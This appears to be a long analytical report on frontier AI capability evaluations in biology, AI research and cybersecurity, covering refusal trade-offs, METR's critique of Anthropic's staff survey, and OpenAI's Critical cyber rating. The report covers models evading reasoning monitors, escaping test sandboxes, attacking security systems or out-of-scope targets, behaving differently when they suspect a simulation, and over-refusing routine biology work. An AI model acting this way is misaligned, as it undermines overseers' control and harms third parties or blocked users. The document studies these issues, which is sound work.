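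Harmful requests are presumably rare, so even a small rise in wrong refusals affects many people. If one in 1,000 biology requests were harmful and SecureBio's rates applied to all biology requests, Astra would refuse about 370 more legitimate requests than Sol out of every 10,000 requests, and fewer than two more harmful ones. That is about 220 more wrong refusals for each additional harmful request refused. The actual ratio is probably lower, since everyday questions are likely to be easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test. Whether the added protection justifies the wrong refusals depends on how much a single refusal hinders an attacker, who can rephrase the question or use another model.

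Developers differ widely in how they balance refusing dangerous requests against helping with routine ones. xAI reported that its Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks in one biology benchmark and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model tested exceeded 50% on both. Models may have failed some routine tasks because they lacked the ability rather than because they refused, but either way, a researcher would often have to do without help on routine work.

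OpenAI's main response is to give verified users more access. Its programme for biology research lets eligible life-science organisations get help with some work that could also be misused, while OpenAI continues to monitor use and block the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a later model in its life-science series, also includes trust-based access among the safeguards. This should reduce the burden on drug companies and established institutes, but it does less for students or independent researchers who have no eligible organisation to vouch for them.

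Anthropic's experience suggests that the cost to the developer is tolerable. After nine months with the ASL-3 safeguards, it reported that it had been able to implement them alone and "at reasonable costs". This is Anthropic's judgement of its own expenses, and it does not include losses to blocked users.

### Precaution works once per level

Once a developer has applied the safeguards for High to all its strong models, further ambiguous results at that level don't change which safeguards it uses. The next decision concerns Critical, where precaution will be much harder. Anthropic warned that the protections it had envisaged for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic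 gave this as one reason for restructuring its policy.

A developer that cannot put the required safeguards in place can follow the same precautionary rule only by withholding the model. Few companies would do that because of a test result they do not know how to interpret. Companies' precautions in 2025 are therefore little evidence of how they will behave at the next threshold, where acting on doubt could mean not releasing a product.

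To prepare for threats at the Critical level, OpenAI is developing four scenarios and has held a two-day meeting with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to discuss the bottlenecks, tests and possible safeguards. A developer can also tighten safeguards gradually. GPT-6 Astra has a stricter setting for high-risk situations, which makes it decline a wider range of biology requests that have both peaceful and harmful uses. A company could extend that setting to more users when the tests for Critical become ambiguous, without first deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

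A precautionary decision will be harder to time than it was in 2025, because OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical capability during development. The decision would have to rest on results from an unfinished model or on a forecast of what the next model can do.

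## AI research ability: from task suites to staff judgement

A model that is good at AI research may have its largest effect before outsiders can use it, by helping the company that built it develop the next model, whereas a model that could help make biological weapons is dangerous mainly once outsiders have access. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI research ability. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold, although most of the company's tests could no longer show this. In November OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached one of its thresholds.

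### Why AI research has its own thresholds

Anthropic set its threshold partly because models that do much of the work of AI research could make AI progress too fast for developers' methods of assessing and reducing risk to keep up. It also regards this ability as an early warning, since a model that can automate AI research may soon automate other research. In its current policy, Anthropic lists energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where very fast progress could threaten international security. It tests only AI research for now, because models are probably strongest there and the ability is easier to assess.

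The companies define the ability in quite different ways.

| Company and date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, early February 2026 (AI R&D-4) | The model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" |
| Anthropic, early February 2026 (AI R&D-5) | The model can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation |
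| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a better research scientist than any human, or a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

"Effective scaling" combines growth in computing power with growth in the efficiency of algorithms. In Anthropic's example, each grows threefold in a normal year, which makes ninefold growth together. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

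Claims that a model can replace a researcher, assist one, or speed up the whole field each need different evidence. A model that needs a human to choose its projects cannot replace a researcher, but it might still speed up research enormously.

### The tests that stopped ruling the ability out

Anthropic had built two suites of research tasks for AI R&D-4. It still ran an older test for a lower "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's estimates of how much human work some cut-offs represent.

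| Task | Cut-off | Opus 4.6 | Human work at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up kernels, the small programs that do a model's core calculations | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with experimental software) | Between 1 and 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series, medium version (lower is better) | 5.8 | 5.76 | 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86, missed | No estimate |
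| Building software that makes a weaker model better at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot to move, two versions | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 | 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8%, missed | 40 hours |
| Second suite, based on Anthropic's own research | 0.6 | 0.612 | No estimate |
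| Checkpoint: 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 22.5 solved | 21.24 solved, missed | More than 1 hour per problem |

Anthropic called most of these tests saturated, meaning that the model had passed the cut-offs. Several still left room for higher scores, since there is no obvious limit to how much faster a kernel can run, and 0.612 on the second suite is well below the maximum. Anthropic could therefore still have used the tests to compare Opus 4.6 with later models, but it could no longer use them to rule out the ability in Opus 4.6. For the second suite, it had chosen 0.6 as the score below which it could confidently rule the ability out, while a higher score only called for a closer look. Opus 4.5 had already passed that threshold with 0.604.

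Anthropic ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the best result, which made passing easier. A model with a 5% chance of reaching a cut-off in one attempt would reach it at least once in 30 attempts about 79% of the time. On the medium forecasting task, Opus 4.6 succeeded in only one trial. Counting the best attempt is sensible when the aim is to rule an ability out, but the typical attempt matters more when judging whether a model could replace a researcher.

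Opus 4.6 narrowly missed the cut-off on the older checkpoint test, which seems odd because that cut-off was meant for a lower level of ability. Faulty problems may explain this. Anthropic considered all 45 problems valid, but if three were unsolvable for the reasons OpenAI found elsewhere in SWE-bench Verified, the model solved slightly more than half of the other 42, which is enough to pass.

The kernel result was the most worrying. Anthropic estimated that an expert would take about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with its usual software and more than twice that with experimental software. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools, rather than the model, were limiting some of its ability. A developer that wants to rule out an ability must therefore consider what the model could do with software that does not exist yet.

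Testing a model is itself a form of AI research, so a model can be used to help test itself, a difficulty that biology mostly lacks. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, often under time pressure. The company saw no sign that the model had dangerous goals and did not consider this a significant risk in this case. But it warned that teams may come to accept changes to their tests that they don't fully understand.

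### The survey of 16 employees

Because the tests were no longer decisive, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher.

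Anthropic then contacted the five respondents who had given the more worrying answers, because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with the view that the model would replace a researcher, such as saying it would fail at week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

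Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided on this basis that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic described the case for this conclusion as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it very likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

It makes sense to ask employees because the threshold concerns a job at Anthropic and they know what that job involves. They had also seen strengths and weaknesses that a set of short tasks would miss. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the work, and it sometimes finished an entry-level researcher's week-long task in under a day with some human guidance. But it often overlooked simple solutions, had trouble revising its plans and lost track of large codebases.

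In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a fair summary of the outside reaction, Mowshowitz thought the release was correct but that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not get the right answer for a stronger model.

### METR's objections

Anthropic also used the survey in its February 2026 risk report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

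The most serious fault was that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the model's chance of crossing the threshold at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported a result of 0 of 16. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, and the first line stated that the answers would help decide whether to rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

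Anthropic followed up only with the five people who saw more risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If five of the 16 misread the question as asking about something easier, a few of the other eleven may have had something harder in mind. METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic intended it. The accurate result was therefore 15 answers below 50% and one unclear answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

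A sample of 16 people is small, but the survey's wording matters more than its size. If the 16 had been chosen at random and none had said yes, up to about 17% of all staff could still have said yes (at 95% confidence). With the original five yes answers, the range is roughly 11% to 59%. A larger survey would narrow these ranges, but it wouldn't help if most employees made the same mistake about what the model could do with better tools. METR was especially doubtful that people could judge this for a model they had not used much.

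Employees also have an interest in the outcome, because their company earns money from its models. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but it found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The temptation to bias the result was probably modest here, because a different answer would have changed little. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the risks from a misaligned model were acceptable. Anthropic had decided to write that case regardless of the survey's results.

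METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but noted that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. This is quite reassuring about Opus 4.6, but evidence from months of public use isn't available before a release.

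### What took the survey's place

Anthropic had already started to make its safeguards less dependent on such judgements. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every stronger frontier model. In these reports, a developer assesses whether a model might undermine the company's work and which controls would stop it. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 a few days after releasing the model. This resembles the precaution it took in biology, but it was much less burdensome because it mainly required a written argument.

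Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, with its most capable model and concluded that the new model did not advance the frontier of capability. A developer can make this argument even with tests that can't rule anything out, because the tests only have to rank two models. But any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to the argument, and the argument doesn't work when the new model is the strongest.

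The threshold changed as well. Under the July policy, it is met if a model could replace the entire research staff, rather than one entry-level researcher, or if the pace of AI progress doubles. The first condition is much harder to meet than the old AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model could pass long before it could replace the whole staff. The second covers a danger that AI R&D-4 missed. METR had pointed out that AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans only chose the direction. This could speed up progress enormously without full automation.

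A company can try to measure the pace of progress, for example with a capability index. Anthropic compares this pace with the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must then judge whether automation caused the change, because extra staff or computing power could also speed up progress. A doubling of the pace becomes clear in the data only after the acceleration has been under way for some time. Anthropic therefore also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, which again requires judgement.

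By November, Anthropic thought it might soon meet this condition, and Cotra thought it already had. The disagreement continued under the newer condition, but it was now about a question that outsiders such as METR could investigate by examining company records.

### Productivity studies and records of real work

If a threshold concerns the speed of research, the obvious evidence is how much faster researchers work with AI. In the Opus 4.6 survey, employees estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, or a doubling of output. The mean was 152%, but one very high answer can account for much of the difference. If all 16 respondents gave an estimate and only one answered 700%, the mean of the others was about 115%.

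Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users and produced higher estimates. People who benefit most from AI tend to use it most, so estimates based on heavy users overstate the average benefit. A survey of all staff avoids this problem but includes people who have barely learned to use the model.

People are also poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys.

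Randomised trials have become harder to run as AI has become more useful. When METR repeated its experiment with newer tools, some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. This can make a trial underestimate the speed-up from AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take four hours without AI. With AI, half of them take one hour and the rest still take four, so the average falls to 2.5 hours and the developer works 1.6 times as fast. If the developer withholds 40 of the tasks on which AI helps, the remaining tasks take an average of 3.5 hours with AI, and the measured speed-up is only 1.14 times.

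Records of real work tend to have the opposite bias. Engineers usually give a model tasks they expect it to do well, so a log of its work shows too many successes, and the failures are more informative. Anthropic examined how its staff used Claude Code, its coding tool, and found a significant number of real tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This may be better evidence than the survey for a threshold that requires full replacement. It would be much weaker evidence against a general speed-up, because a model can fail many tasks and still save its users a lot of time.

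Even an accurate measure of researchers' productivity does not show how fast AI is progressing. If a researcher spends 40% of the day writing code and AI makes that part three times faster, the whole job gets only 1.36 times faster. Researchers who design experiments faster may also have to wait for the same limited supply of chips. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. METR recommended also tracking more direct signs of progress, such as gains in the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research.

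### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

In July 2026, none of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reached the High level for AI self-improvement. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level but that its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, had not. Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI released outside the company. OpenAI presented the rating as a finding, whereas it had rated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution.

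To rate Astra High, OpenAI had to show that the model had the ability, but to rate Sol below High, it had to rule the ability out. A fully saturated suite could not have done that, so Sol's rating depends on tests or other evidence on which Sol could still have done better.

Sol's rating is the one most worth rechecking if better tools become available. Opus 4.6 more than doubled its kernel result when Anthropic changed the software around it, and a similar gain could push a model past a cut-off without further training. The two companies' ratings are also hard to compare. An assistant as good as a mid-career engineer might roughly double a researcher's output, and the typical respondent in Anthropic's survey already reported that gain from Opus 4.6. Taken at face value, those estimates would put Opus 4.6 near OpenAI's High threshold, even though Anthropic placed it below AI R&D-4. The estimates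 may well be too high, but a model can be a powerful assistant long before it can replace anyone.

Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for acknowledging the High rating "rather than dodging". OpenAI responded to the rating with closer monitoring and more alignment checks, which Mowshowitz considered worthwhile but probably not enough if the stakes were highest. Some of that monitoring relies on reading the model's written reasoning, and in some tests Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring. Monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both the reasoning and the model's actions.

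## Cybersecurity: crossing the highest threshold and releasing in stages

A developer can test a model's hacking ability directly by having it attack real software on an isolated computer, but it cannot test the risk of biological weapons by letting novices try to build one. OpenAI could therefore still apply a capability threshold in cybersecurity after some of its tests had saturated. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level in its framework, and gave different users access to different abilities in stages.

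### OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels

An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, and a hardened system is one with strong protections against attack.

OpenAI counts a model as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model could do this by automating complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. To reach Critical, a model has to meet one of two conditions:

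- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help.
- It can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The rating, for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, was a precaution, like the one for ChatGPT agent in biology. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reported that OpenAI extended the same approach to a general-purpose model in March. By September, OpenAI had retired two of its tests for High because models had saturated them. This had little effect on the rule, because OpenAI was already applying the High safeguards to its strongest models and the open question was whether a model had reached Critical.

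GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI found that it could discover flaws and build parts of exploits, but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Finding zero-days is not enough to reach Critical, since Sol found several in widely used software and mobile systems, according to *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* by Irregular, a security lab that tests models for AI companies and governments.

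### The first warning

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. As a precaution, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights and restricted Astra's access to networks and tools. It also set up monitors to read the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training and testing.

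OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the work being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI also slowed down because its models had broken into Hugging Face earlier that summer while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28. The break-in and the warning about Astra came so close together that it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have done because of the threshold alone. The break-in also showed that a test of hacking ability can itself cause the harm the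 developer is trying to prevent, so safeguards have to start during development.

### A perfect score on ExploitBench

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a description, standard tools and the code that fixed the flaw, then tries to develop an exploit. The scoring program checks for 16 signs of progress over five attempts, and a complete exploit in any attempt earns full credit.

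Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. This is less impressive than it seems, because a model needs only one success in five attempts at each flaw. If each attempt independently had a 70% chance of success, a model would have about a 90% chance of a perfect score (0.9976⁴¹). The benchmark also supplies the flaws, so it doesn't test whether a model can discover them. Gooding adds in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the score doesn't show whether a model could break into a fully deployed browser.

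OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from its training. OpenAI therefore built a newer version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

The table compares Astra with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added later in September and rated High. Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and the other figures come from the system card.

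| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8 | 81.7% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, newer version | Exploit recently published flaws in V8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in the parts of browsers that run web pages' code | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in many kinds of software | 22.1% | 42.4% |
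| Sandbox Bench | Break through software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

On the original ExploitBench, the two models look fairly close. On the newer version, Astra succeeds almost six times as often, so the original's ceiling had hidden much of the difference. The newer figure counts only complete exploits, so the fall in Astra's score from 100% to 31.5% does not measure contamination.

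### Attacks on real software

None of these tests could establish that Astra had reached Critical, so OpenAI had it attack a widely used browser and a hardened operating system in a laboratory. Astra received a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and could run up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety and checked its findings but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

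After 29 hours, Astra had a complete working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public version, and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the products' names.

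On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company could reach this conclusion even though its benchmark was saturated, because the threshold describes what a model does to real systems. People can tell whether a break-in succeeded without a cut-off score, and the software's makers can confirm that the flaws exist.

If Astra had failed to break in, OpenAI could not have ruled out the ability on that evidence alone. OpenAI relied on its automated tests to rate GPT-6 Sol below Critical. They showed no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new rating is only as reliable as the older model's.

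The published evidence also doesn't fully establish the first Critical condition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system. Astra found other zero-days during testing, but some were in software that lacked its full protections. OpenAI may have stronger evidence that it cannot safely publish.

### Who got which functions

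OpenAI began to release Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. Its framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It gave the strongest hacking functions to far fewer people than the rest of the model, mainly through Daybreak, its access programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the order of the general release.

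| When | Who | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | OpenAI's employees, with restrictions at first | Coding and research under monitoring |
| At launch | A small group of testers | Advanced cybersecurity work |
| September 3 | A limited set of Daybreak organisations | The model with full cybersecurity safeguards |
| Announced for the following days | Paying ChatGPT users and software developers | General use, including code review and repairs, but not the creation of exploits |
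| Announced for the following weeks | Verified defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme | Checking whether flaws are exploitable, analysing malware and improving the detection of attacks |
| November 5 | Selected customers in the Daybreak Red programme | GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised in security |

How much hacking work Astra completes depends heavily on which version a person can use. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to create an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, while Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For authorised mock attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced hacking work.

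These limits protect the public only if attackers can't get around them. Without its additional filters, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies tried to break the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own attackers, which could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks, and the company then took measures against them. Attackers could also get around the limits with a stolen Daybreak Blue account, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

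Staged access also hinders defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The monitors can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but tasks run through the interface for software developers stop. Gooding reports that OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak access, initially giving priority to American utilities, local governments and other defenders with small security budgets. The subsidy helps organisations that qualify, provided they get access before attackers have similar tools.

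### No level above Critical

OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported. Twelve days after releasing GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI gave the same rating to both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The rating had distinguished GPT-6 Astra from the cheaper GPT-6 Sol in September, but by November it no longer distinguished the new Astra from the new Sol, or either of them from GPT-6 Astra.

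A rating scale can therefore saturate, just as a benchmark can. OpenAI still has to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient for each new model, and it described the safeguards for GPT-6.2 as its strongest yet. But the framework has no higher capability level at which the company must strengthen them again.

Models at the top level can still differ in important ways. Irregular estimated that a successful attack with GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. If a later Critical model cut the cost by two-thirds again, an attacker with a fixed budget could carry out three times as many successful attacks, but the model's rating would stay the same. A later model might also be faster, more reliable or able to attack more kinds of systems.

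Mowshowitz wrote that he would worry more about a possible Critical rating in biology if GPT-6.2 were not already Critical in cybersecurity. This reasoning is reasonable for protections that cover both risks, such as the security of the model's weights. It is less reassuring about misuse, because filters that stop hacking requests do not stop biological ones.

### Harder tests on real systems

Testers had started looking for harder tests well before Astra. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that by the end of 2025 his company considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated". He wants tests that involve longer attacks in realistic environments and also measure the effort and cost of success.

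Irregular released one such benchmark, FrontierCyber, in late June 2026. In it, models attack real phones, databases and other software with no planted flaws. Every model starts from the same position with the same goal, such as reading a protected file, but gets no hints about how to reach it. A hidden marker that becomes visible only after a successful attack proves that the model reached the goal. Irregular also records partial progress, so a model that finds a real flaw but can't complete the attack gets a different result from one that finds nothing.

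This realism means that nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is, or whether it has a solution. A model that misses a planted flaw has failed at something possible, but a failure in FrontierCyber might only mean that the software is secure. Irregular therefore estimates the difficulty of each challenge before the test, checks the estimate against the results and draws conclusions only from the whole set of challenges. Models can be validly compared only if they take the same version of the test at the same time, because a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September.

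Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, which leaves both models plenty of headroom. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's difficulty estimates are still rough.

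Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top group, "Elite". This is weak evidence of a limit, since a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 5% of the time. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's laboratory results. This could be because OpenAI let Astra use the web and many helper agents on a few chosen targets, while Irregular kept it off the public internet and tested it on many systems. Even so, Irregular's results are stronger evidence of a large increase in ability than of crossing the Critical threshold as it is worded.

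Two other tests aim at the upper end of the scale. In July, the security company ZeroPath published one that requires a model to find and exploit a zero-day in some of the most important software on the internet. ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) reports that every model scored zero. A test like this can clearly show when a model first succeeds, but until then it can't show which models are getting closer.

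The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, built a company network called Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed the network's security and left no deliberate way in. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cybersecurity safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Zero Energy therefore distinguishes the High model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the two Critical models, but not the Critical models from each other. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

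The result still prompted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to say that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### A developer that grades its own model

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, chose most of the tests and decided that Astra had met it. Outsiders cannot easily compare the rating with other companies' decisions. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of the model's system card, it had saturated nearly all existing hacking benchmarks and could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities with little human guidance. It is unclear whether the model would have counted as Critical on OpenAI's scale.

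Bot Mutiny objected that every figure in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Cyber came from the company's own tests. The criticism is fair for the benchmark scores, but outsiders can check some of the results. OpenAI reported that the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. Mozilla could examine each flaw and began releasing fixes.

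The Zero Energy result is the best reply to doubts about Astra's rating. A government institute obtained it with its own test three months after OpenAI's decision. The result concerns much the same ability as the second Critical condition, which is carrying out a new attack on a well-protected network from start to finish. Either condition is enough for a Critical rating, so the missing evidence about "many" systems matters less.

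OpenAI also had reasons to avoid the rating, which brought delays, expensive monitoring and limits on what it could sell. A company that grades itself is more likely to be too generous when it rates a model below a threshold or judges its safeguards sufficient, so those decisions most need outside checks.

OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour by giving models very hard hacking tasks and watching whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. AISI also gave Astra hard tasks, but with apparent access to the internet. Gooding reports that Astra tried to attack simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. Astra often recognised that the environment might be a simulation, so it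 might behave differently in a real one. OpenAI included these findings in the system card, but Gooding criticised the company for leaving them out of the launch announcement, which presented Astra as much better behaved than its predecessor.

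## Designing tests that saturate more slowly

AISI expected its Zero Energy network to challenge models for much longer than it did, and other test designers have made similar misjudgments. One group built a set of tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. The group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that by 2028 models might handle tasks that take people seven minutes, and by the end of the decade, tasks that take 30 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra can probably already handle tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. Because Astra nearly saturated the set, a more cautious range is 8 minutes to an hour.

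One way to slow saturation is to write harder tasks, but a designer first needs a way to measure difficulty. METR uses the time a skilled person takes to do a task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describe the calculation:

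1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the task length rises. On this scale, going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from ten to twenty.
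4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR then repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data, drawing first from groups of similar tasks, then from the tasks in each group, then from the attempts. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval.

If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the model's horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is:

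- p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When the task length t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. It succeeds 80% of the time at a length of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster. That rate is an average, and success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

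### Why the upper bound loosens

To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in the suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so more than half of that interval lay beyond the longest task.

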